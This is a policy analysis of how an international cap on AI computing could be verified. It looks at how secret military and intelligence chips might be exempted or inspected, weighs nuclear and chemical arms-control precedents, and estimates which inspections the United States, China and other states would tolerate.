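American rules keep secret work off commercial chips. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), which sets the Pentagon's requirements for cloud companies, requires a company to run secret work, called Level 6, on infrastructure separate from everything else it operates, though the Pentagon expects that infrastructure to be a close copy of the commercial version. At Level 2, which covers public and low-risk information, military work can share a cloud with any of the company's other customers.

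Government agencies can share machines that handle secret work. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* summarizes an earlier edition of the rules, under which software separation is enough between federal tenants but everyone else's work must run on physically separate equipment. An inspector in an ordinary American data center might therefore come across unclassified military work but should not find secret work. In a data hall used for secret work, an inspector could be close to several agencies' work at once.

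### What each inspection would expose

If inspectors counted the chips in a secret hall, a rival would learn where the hall is and how much computing it holds, but not which agency uses the chips or why. The existence of such halls in the United States is already public, since Microsoft advertises a secret-level cloud in three regions more than 500 miles apart, but a count would also reveal their addresses and the number of chips.

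Inspecting training runs could reveal much more than counting chips, even if inspectors used only a power meter. A data hall that serves military analysts uses more electricity when they are busier, and their work may surge before an operation. The Decoder reports that models on classified systems have already helped analyze targets in Iran. A rival with live power readings might get some warning of an attack, which it would not get from a chip count every few months.

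Inspection methods that repeat a computation need access to its data. Sealed computers that re-ran a sample of requests would have to read them, and a request might name a target or an informant. If the Pentagon trained a model on surveillance reports, the training transcript would contain those reports and the finished weights might retain parts of them. A leak could therefore expose an intelligence service's sources, whereas a company would lose its lead over competitors.

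The Pentagon lets some outsiders check how it uses AI. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the company runs its own safety software on the classified deployment and keeps cleared staff involved, so that it can check that nobody crosses agreed limits. But these staff hold American security clearances, which a treaty inspector from China would not have. Even with cleared staff, the agreement excludes military intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency, which would need a separate agreement.

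### When the site itself is the secret

Some governments go further and hide that a facility or organization exists at all. The United States created the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs its spy satellites, in 1961 and did not officially acknowledge it until 1992. An intelligence agency might also want to hide the existence of a computing site, perhaps because the site is on an ally's territory or because its size would reveal what the agency can do.

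Under a chip count, an intelligence agency with a secret computing site must either list the site, which reveals it, or leave it out, which breaks the agreement. Keeping the list confidential doesn't help much, because the agency is worried about the rival state, which still receives the list. The superpowers classified the site lists they exchanged under START, but that only hid the lists from the public.

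A state could instead declare how many chips it keeps at unlisted sites without saying where, since a cap on holdings applies to the total. Inspectors could pick some of those chips by serial number and ask the state to bring them to an embassy, as Avellar and Grunewald proposed for export controls. This would show that the declared chips existed, but it would not rule out undeclared ones.

Secret sites would also give cheaters an excuse. If satellite analysts found an unlisted data center, its owner could claim it was a permitted secret site. A state could partly solve this by giving its rival a cryptographic commitment to each secret site's coordinates and chip count. If the rival found a site, the state would reveal the record behind that commitment alone, proving that it had declared the site in advance. Arms control researchers have suggested similar sealed declarations for nuclear sites.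 The rival would still have to find a site before it could check anything there, and Baker and colleagues rely partly on whistleblowers, interviews and spies to find hidden data centers. Whistleblowers and interviews would probably work worst at secret sites, where they are needed most, because people who work there can go to prison for talking about their work.

### Ways to handle secret chips

Negotiators have roughly four options, and they can combine them. The table compares their effects on the two caps.

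| Option | Under a cap on chip holdings | Under a cap on training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect under cover | Checks the number while hiding the equipment | Sealed computers have to read classified records |
| Count the chips but not inspect their use | Checks the cap fully | Leaves all the site's chips free for a forbidden run |
| Move secret work to separate sites | Shows the rival which sites are military | Makes commercial sites easier to inspect, but not the secret ones |
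| Exempt chips up to a ceiling | Lets the state hold that many more | Lets the state train whatever those chips can complete |

Under a cap on chip holdings, a state concedes little by letting inspectors count its chips but not examine how they are used, and it could use covers to hide most of the hall's other contents.

Separating the sites is the easiest option to prepare in advance. Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI data centers off sensitive military bases, where inspections are more likely to expose unrelated secrets. They also recommend not mixing AI chips with other computers, since a building's total power readings are of little use if something else in it draws a lot of power. The United States has already done much of this at the secret level. However, a site with no commercial customers is a more obvious target, and an enemy might hesitate less to attack it.

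Inspection under cover is hardest for training runs, because the cover would have to hide the content of the records while sealed computers processed it. No government has trusted such computers with secrets of this kind. An exemption avoids the problem by leaving the chips uninspected, and negotiators can calculate what is lost by doing so.

### How large an exemption could be

Suppose a state has 2 million AI chips and its military may keep 5% of them away from inspectors. That makes 100,000 uninspected chips, as many as in the earlier example. At 40% utilisation, they could complete a training run of 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, which is three and a half times a cap of 10^26 FLOP.

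The largest safe exemption follows from the run that negotiators want to prevent:

exempt chips < forbidden FLOP ÷ (FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds)

For a run of 10^25 FLOP over 100 days, this gives:

10^25 ÷ (10^15 × 0.40 × 8,640,000) ≈ 2,900 chips

A state could do the same run with only about 800 chips by spreading it over a year. The table gives approximate figures for other sizes.

| Run to prevent | Chips needed for 100 days | Chips needed for a year |
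|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 7,900 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 800 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 80 |

An exemption of 2,900 chips, about 0.15% of the stock, might be enough to answer users' questions. If each group of 128 chips produced 100,000 tokens a second, as in the earlier example of limited traffic, 2,900 chips could give each of GenAI.mil's 1.3 million users about 150,000 tokens a day. But the exemption would not be enough for other secret work. El Capitan, the American supercomputer for classified nuclear weapons research, has about 44,500 processors, each roughly as fast at AI arithmetic as a chip in the example. It alone could complete a training run of about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

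The ceiling on exempt chips would also have to fall over time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a ceiling that was safe at 2,900 chips would have to fall to about 970 after one year and 320 after two. Negotiators would have to define the ceiling by computing power, so that the owner couldn't gain capacity by replacing old chips with faster ones. They would also have to apply it to the whole state, because otherwise ten agencies could each claim 2,900 chips and link them.

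A ceiling is useful only if inspectors can check it, and they can't visit a secret site. They can instead add up all the chips the state has made or bought and subtract those they have counted elsewhere. To show that no more than 2,900 of 2 million chips are missing, the production and purchase records would have to be accurate to within about 0.15%. Current estimates of China's total are far less precise. Inspectors could check the number much more easily at sites the state is willing to declare, so exempting a site from questions about how its chips are used is safer than exempting it from the count.

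The state could exempt more chips if it accepted limits on how they were connected. If 100,000 exempt chips were split into groups of 128, with only slow links between groups, there would be about 780 groups, and each would take around six years to reach 10^25 FLOP. The state could then use the chips to answer secret questions without inspectors reading them. Inspectors would still need to see and seal the cables, and training distributed across groups could weaken the limit. Nuclear weapons simulations also need fast links, so the El Capitan supercomputer would require some other arrangement.

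The same 100,000 chips matter much less under a cap on holdings than under a cap on training runs. If both rivals may have 2 million chips, a secret 100,000 is an extra 5%, which gives one of them a small advantage in total computing. Under a cap on training runs, those chips let that state carry out a run larger than the cap allows. The difference would disappear if the cap on holdings were set low in order to make large runs impossible.

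### Submarine fuel

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) bans most of its members from making nuclear weapons but not from using reactors to power warships. When governments negotiated the standard inspection agreement (INFCIRC/153) in 1970, some, including Italy, wanted to keep that option. A navy would not want inspectors measuring the fuel inside its submarines, so paragraph 14 of the agreement lets a state withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a military use that the treaty allows.

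The state must tell the IAEA what it is doing, promise not to make explosives with the material, and report the total quantity and composition of what it has withdrawn. The two sides agree on when inspections stop, and inspections resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use. The agency has no right to approve the military activity or to learn classified details about it.

No state used paragraph 14 for half a century. Canada planned to buy nuclear submarines in 1987 but dropped the idea two years later. In September 2021, Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS, a partnership to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. British and American submarines run on weapons-grade uranium, and each reactor holds enough for several bombs.

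China argues that transferring naval reactors to Australia would violate the purpose of the NPT and that all IAEA members should decide how to handle it. The AUKUS governments reply that the treaty permits naval reactors and that the arrangement is a matter for Australia and the IAEA. They also say that the reactors will arrive welded shut and that Australia will not enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. Many critics worry less about Australia than about the next country, which might make its own fuel, withdraw it from inspection for a submarine program and divert some to a bomb.

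The exemption probably helped the agreement more than it harmed it. It removed an objection from states that might otherwise have resisted inspections, and most of the NPT's members accepted the standard agreement. The AUKUS dispute has not reversed that acceptance. But the exemption did little harm largely because no state used it, whereas armed forces would use an exemption for AI chips from the first day.

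Paragraph 14 also fits a cap on chip holdings much better than one on training runs. Inspectors can measure the uranium that comes back from a submarine to look for a shortfall, and they can count the chips that come back from a secret site to check that none are missing. But the chips look the same whether they were used to translate intercepted messages or to train a forbidden model.

### The American exclusion

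The United States signed its own version of the IAEA's Additional Protocol in 1998. It accepted the same text as states without nuclear weapons, but added a clause that excludes inspectors from "activities with direct national security significance" and from the places and information associated with them. The United States alone decides when the exclusion applies. It can also use managed access instead of keeping inspectors out altogether.

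The Senate consented to the American protocol in 2004, after the administration assured it that inspectors would not reach sensitive activities. It probably would not have agreed without the exclusion or something like it. The protocol came into force in 2009.

The American right to keep nuclear sites closed to inspectors on national security grounds did very little harm to other countries, because inspections in the United States were never meant to show that it had no nuclear weapons. Since the 1960s, American presidents had offered to open civilian plants mainly to reassure countries such as West Germany and Japan that inspections would not put their industries at a disadvantage. But a cap on AI would apply to the United States too. If the United States or China could close any data center to inspectors by calling it important to national security, the other would have little reason to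 trust the remaining inspections.

American law on chemical weapons comes closer to that situation, because the Chemical Weapons Convention does bind the United States. Congress's 1998 act implementing the convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention has no such exemption. The clause did not keep the United States out of the convention, but a refusal would have invited other governments to refuse inspections too.

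### Military clauses in draft AI treaties

Most published proposals for AI treaties cover the armed forces. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban on the "civilian or military" development, possession and use of AI systems above a set amount of computing. *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a proposal for a network of national safety institutes to audit models above a threshold. The audits would "ideally" include military models, which suggests that the drafters expected resistance.

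How much sense an exemption makes depends on the reason for the cap. If the danger is that a model will escape human control, it doesn't matter whether a company or an army trained it, and one exempt run could cause the disaster. If states mainly want to keep a rival from gaining a large advantage, they can tolerate a small secret pool of chips on each side.

Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* suggests monitoring only the computing that goes into military AI, which is the opposite of exempting it. That would spare commercial developers but direct inspectors to the chips that states most want to hide. It would also give states a reason to call military projects civilian.

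The November 2025 draft on superintelligence by Scher and his co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute covers military and intelligence computing in the most detail. It requires every cluster above its limit of 16 H100s, expressly including every supercomputer, to be at a declared site. States must register the location, type and number of the chips and how they are connected, and update the register at least every 90 days. The draft does not exempt armed forces or intelligence agencies from these requirements.

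The draft is more flexible about how inspectors verify what the chips do. Article VII lets them treat facilities differently depending on how important each is to national security. Sensitive facilities could have more automated monitoring, stricter security and less physical access for foreigners. The commentary says that militaries and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centers, but that it would still be necessary to check that they weren't doing dangerous AI work. It also concedes that different rules for different sites could look unfair and weaken support for the agreement.

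The draft treaty doesn't allow this flexibility for training. Under Article IV, a state must report any run above 10^22 FLOP in advance and give the treaty's technical staff supervised access to all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. The draft allows exceptions for activities such as safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and for others that the head of the technical body considers safe, but it doesn't mention defense.

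These rules would apply to even modest military projects. Suppose the Pentagon wanted to train a model with 10^11 parameters on 20 billion tokens of intelligence reports. By the usual formula, the run would take 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, so a Chinese inspector could veto it and the treaty's staff could examine the reports. In the commentary, the protections for classified training data are access logs and safeguards against copying. An intelligence agency would be more likely to keep its runs below 10^22 FLOP, or to oppose the treaty, than to accept such an inspection.

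## Which inspections states would accept

No government has yet had to decide whether to let foreign inspectors check its AI, so forecasts have to rely on how governments behaved in similar cases. A state tolerates a form of inspection if it would agree to it in return for something it values, as long as its rivals accepted the same inspection. It doesn't have to support the limit that the inspectors are checking. A government that opposes any cap on AI might still find a chip count harmless, while one that badly wants a cap might refuse to show a rival its training records.

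The best evidence of which inspections a state would accept would be its official position on being inspected at home, but neither the US nor the Chinese government appears to have taken one. The next best is whether a government has let inspectors in or kept them out, because either choice usually has drawbacks for it. Laws are weaker evidence because a government that wants a treaty can change them, and statements by scholars and companies are the weakest. A state's demands of other countries are a poor guide to what it would accept. The United States once proposed missile inspections that it later decided it could not accept itself.

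States could be asked to tolerate four forms of inspection:

- **Remote count:** inspectors check a list of chips from outside, using satellite pictures, location checks or chips sent to an embassy.
- **On-site count:** inspectors enter the building and read serial numbers.
- **Sealed run check:** isolated computers examine the records of a training run and report little more than a verdict.
- **Open run inspection:** inspectors read the code, data and saved copies of the model themselves.

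### What Washington asks of other countries

Congress is close to requiring something like a chip count for American chips abroad. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. On December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott agreed to attach it and two other export bills to the annual defense bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The act will probably become law, because the plan needed no further approval from committee leaders and Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. The final text was not yet public on December 4.

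Faisal describes the Chip Security Act as requiring the Commerce Department to make companies either track where exported AI chips are or monitor inventories of them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. It lists several mechanisms, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories", and any one of them is enough. Commerce would choose the mechanism and have up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman objects that periodic visits need not be surprise visits, so an owner could move chips beforehand. The requirement applies only to chips that companies export or move within a foreign country, so an American data center would not have to track its chips.

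On November 30, without waiting for the law, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States must run its Fleet Intelligence software. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips and uses signal delays, among other data, to check whether each one is where it should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the location is accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China but not which building it is in. Nvidia will also send inspectors to sites, according to Udinmwen's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines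 attached* (2026).

Some American demands already go beyond counting. Nvidia now wants neoclouds to list their customers and how much capacity each one needs before it allocates any chips, according to Faisal's *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (2026). Under a US rule that took effect on November 19, an overseas data center needs a license to provide more than 12 million points of processing performance, or roughly 760 H100s, to Chinese companies. To enforce that rule, officials must ask who is using the chips, but not what model those users are training.

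Technical objections to tracking can be bargaining positions. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster says that Nvidia, a member of the group, privately told him it could meet the requirements (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

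A supplier's own count may not satisfy skeptics either. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Bloomberg earlier in 2026 that he had "counted every one" of the chips the company shipped to Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that at hearings in December, Huang said he had not known that chips were going to China through Megaspeed, and Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged him on whether the count had covered them all. Rival governments would have even less reason to accept a number from an interested party.

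### What Washington might accept at home

In the United States, Congress is debating access to models rather than chips. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. Hashim and colleagues point out that it would also let the government set bounds on "inputs to the development of frontier models", which could presumably include the size of a training run. Most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. The act's only Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, says it brings in "an outside set of eyes", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

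Two competing bills would rely on independent organizations instead of government staff. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that a draft Anthropic has shown to lawmakers would do the same, and would let companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by December 31. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) notes that the promises are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

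American companies can evidently accept close examination of their models by outsiders. But these outsiders would answer to American law, and the companies would choose and pay some of them. A treaty inspector would answer at least partly to Beijing. Anthropic's redactions from METR's report suggest that the company would resist showing such an inspector even material much less revealing than a training transcript. Amodo reports that in July, leading figures from the major AI developers asked Washington to support tools for pacing AI development. That was a request for the means of verification and did not commit them to any particular inspection.

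The United States has protected its companies from inspectors before. Its 1998 law on chemical weapons inspections bars sending samples to laboratories abroad and requires the government to get a warrant if an owner refuses entry. American chemical manufacturers supported the Chemical Weapons Convention after helping to shape its rules on confidential information. American drug companies opposed routine visits under the failed biological weapons protocol. Those visits would have exposed more of how they made their products. AI developers would probably support a chip count, much as the chemical companies supported the convention, but oppose an open inspection of training runs, as the drug companies opposed routine visits.

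### Beijing and the H20

China's clearest official objection to chip tracking came in a dispute over the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to meet American export rules. The United States blocked its sale to China in April 2025 and reversed that decision in July. On July 31, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the chip. The agency cited calls in Congress for location tracking in exported chips, and statements by American experts that tracking and remote shutdown were technically mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the agency published no evidence of any.

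In August 2025 news organizations reported that Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20. Reuters also reported that American authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers, which is unlikely to have reassured Beijing.

The agency objected to technology that a rival might control and the owner can't fully examine. Reading serial numbers on site doesn't require such technology, and neither does satellite monitoring. The dispute is therefore good evidence that China would resist US-designed on-chip location checks, but weak evidence about how it would respond to other ways of counting. Beijing also had a commercial motive, because it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. If that was the main reason for the summons, China might accept location checks on Huawei chips, though Washington would then have to trust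 Huawei.

China also has smuggled chips and domestic chip output to hide. Negotiators could offer an amnesty for chips already in the country and let inspectors tag them without recording where they came from. That would remove much of the objection about smuggling, but Congress spent 2026 investigating smuggling and might not agree.

### Secrecy law and the accounting dispute

Chinese law gives officials ample grounds to turn inspectors away. The state secrets law covers science and technology as well as defense, and since a 2024 revision it has also protected "work secrets", meaning official information that is not a state secret but could do harm if leaked. The Data Security Law of 2021 bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without approval. Officials could probably find a way to apply such rules to an inventory of chips, and more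 easily to the records of a training run.

But China made a deal with American accounting inspectors despite its secrecy rules. For more than a decade, Beijing kept the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board from fully inspecting the auditors of Chinese companies that sold shares in New York, partly because it said the audit papers might contain state secrets. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove those companies from American exchanges. The board and Beijing reached an agreement in August 2022. More than 30 American inspectors then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong reading audit papers, and in December the board announced that it had received complete access.

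This precedent is closer to a run inspection than to a count, since the inspectors read companies' records. It suggests that Beijing will accept such inspections when the benefit is large enough. But two weeks before the agreement, five big state-owned companies, including PetroChina, announced that they would leave the New York exchange. Beijing could therefore accept the inspections while some of its most important companies were already leaving. A cap on training runs would not allow such withdrawals, because any organization that withdrew could carry out a forbidden run. Audit papers are also less valuable to a competitor than the design of a frontier model.

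### What Chinese officials and scholars have said

Official Chinese statements favor monitoring AI but leave open who would do it. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that before the May summit, China's ambassador in Washington urged China and the United States to "check brakes before setting off". But the official Chinese announcement of the dialogue did not give its scope.

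Each side suspects the other's motives. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, says Chinese state media have accused the United States of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports that critics in the United States expect Beijing to use talks as cover for objecting to export controls. These suspicions would make a chip count politically awkward even if it exposed few secrets, because both governments already treat chips as the main object of their rivalry.

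In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, proposes checking models instead. Dong argues that Cold War arms control began before the two sides trusted each other, and that AI verification can too. Dong wants independent tests before a model's release and tamper-evident records of which model runs after it, with cryptography to keep the weights and data hidden. The checks would have to be jointly designed. From Beijing's perspective, Dong writes, evaluations based on American companies' closed models can't be separated from those companies' interests.

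Dong's proposals resemble a sealed run check more than a chip count, which is some evidence against the idea that Beijing would find hardware easier to discuss. But Dong focuses on what models can do and how they behave, and neither the tests nor the records would show how many FLOP were used to train a model.

The joint paper of November 24 is more cautious about what the two governments would accept. Shih and colleagues, who include Wang Dong of Peking University, want to turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims, but they leave the choice of arrangements to further work with public authorities and industry. Chinese scholars at leading universities probably would not publish on this subject with Americans if officials considered it off limits, so the paper is some evidence that Beijing is willing to see verification discussed, but not that it would accept a particular inspection.

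American experts have suggested more modest steps for the coming talks. The Carnegie Endowment proposes limited sharing of information about emerging threats and about methods for detecting dangerous capabilities. This would require no inspectors.

### Hosts, chipmakers and states with few chips

Governments that host foreign-owned data centers depend on their suppliers and can seldom refuse a count of the chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42, of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and Humain, of Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. The UAE made a similar bargain over nuclear power in 2009, giving up uranium enrichment and accepting wider IAEA inspections in exchange for American technology. Saudi Arabia was much slower to accept nuclear inspections, so the Gulf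 states may not all respond the same way.

Cloud companies in Southeast Asia face the same pressure, since they must join Nvidia's monitoring program to become official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Martin (2026) notes in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the new American rules on remote access particularly affect Malaysia and Singapore. But these companies are accepting conditions from a supplier they need, and their governments might be less willing to accept Chinese inspectors on the same terms.

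A state that hosts a data center can admit inspectors but may not be able to show them the training records. The records in an Emirati data center, for example, may belong to an American company, and that company and probably the American government would have to agree. In 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would let foreign governments keep data on Saudi soil under their own laws. If such arrangements spread, a host might sincerely want to allow inspections of training runs but be unable to provide them.

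States that make chips or chipmaking equipment would instead be asked for records of what their factories produce and who buys it. During a chip shortage in 2021, the US Commerce Department asked chip companies around the world for data on their inventories and customers. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC responded but withheld information about specific customers. This suggests that chipmakers could tolerate reporting totals but would resist a registry that let rivals see each customer's orders.

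Taiwan also poses a diplomatic problem, because Beijing would object to it joining a treaty as a state. The IAEA has inspected Taiwan's nuclear plants for decades under an arrangement that involves the United States, so a practical solution is possible.

States with few chips have less to hide, and inspectors would rarely need to examine their training runs. At the speed and utilisation assumed earlier, 2,000 chips would take about four years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, so inspectors could stop after confirming that a state had only 2,000. Such a state may worry more about the inspectors themselves, particularly if it remembers that the CIA used weapons inspections in Iraq to spy. It may also resent a system that polices newcomers while the leading powers keep their advantage.

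Brazil has used a similar argument to reject the IAEA's Additional Protocol, saying that nuclear-armed states should first do more to disarm. But since 1991 Brazil and Argentina have inspected each other's nuclear plants through a joint agency, alongside the IAEA. Regional inspectors might likewise make a chip count acceptable to governments that distrust a body run from Washington, Beijing or Vienna.

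### A judgment for each group

The table gives estimates of what each group would tolerate if every party accepted the same inspection and wanted the agreement, with the confidence in each estimate in brackets. Confidence is highest where a state has accepted or refused something similar, and lowest for sealed checks, which no state has tried.

| Group | Remote count | On-site count | Sealed run check | Open run inspection | Main reasons |
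|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Likely (medium) | Likely at commercial sites (medium) | Possible (low) | Unlikely (high) | Large sites are already visible; companies guard research from rivals |
| China | Possible, but not with American tracking technology (medium) | Possible (low) | Possible (low) | Unlikely (medium) | H20 dispute; smuggled chips and domestic output; deal on audit papers |
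| Host states | Likely (high) | Likely (medium) | Possible if the owners agree (low) | Unlikely (medium) | They need foreign chips but don't control foreign companies' records |
| Chip-making states | Likely (medium) | Likely at data centers, possible at factories (medium) | Possible (low) | Unlikely (medium) | They can report totals but want to protect their customers |
| States with few chips | Likely (low) | Possible, perhaps with regional inspectors (medium) | Possible (low) | Possible (low) | Few model secrets, little trust in inspectors |

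Every group of states, except perhaps those with few chips, seems more likely to tolerate some form of chip count than an open inspection of training runs. It is much less certain that they would accept a count more readily than a sealed check of those runs, particularly in China's case. Beijing could find a sealed check that worked easier to accept than a count that exposed smuggling, but a sealed check that failed could give away a model.

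### When a state might prefer run inspection

Suppose a state's developers already publish most of what a run inspection would reveal, but the state wants to hide how many chips it has. Some Chinese companies come close to this. When DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, it let anyone download the weights and published the main facts about the training run: 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. From these figures, anyone could calculate the size of the run:

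6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek reported how many chips it used to train V3, so an inspector who confirmed that number would tell a rival almost nothing new. The company's total stock of chips was far less certain. SemiAnalysis estimated the total at about 50,000, more than 20 times the number reported for V3. For a company like this, counting chips could reveal more than inspecting the declared training run.

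The advantage shrinks once inspectors look beyond the declared run. They would also have to account for the company's experiments, customers and unreleased models. DeepSeek did not publish its training data, and OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. An inspector who read the full training transcript might find out whether it did, which has nothing to do with the size of the run.

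A state with chips scattered across many small sites, such as 300 data centers with 700 chips each (210,000 in total), might also prefer a run cap. Under a cap on holdings, it would have to list all its chips. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP per run, inspectors might leave the sites alone, since a single site could complete only about 9 × 10^24 FLOP in a year. But if the sites could train together efficiently over long-distance links, they would reach 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks. To rule that out, inspectors would need to examine the links between the sites, so they would have to know where the sites were.

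A state could still try to hide its total number of chips by giving sealed computers a complete list of the chips and their workloads. The computers would report only whether the declared work left enough computing capacity for a forbidden run. The rival would receive a commitment to each site's record, as in the earlier proposal for secret military sites. Inspectors would still have to search for sites the state had left out, and each one they found would bring them closer to knowing the total.
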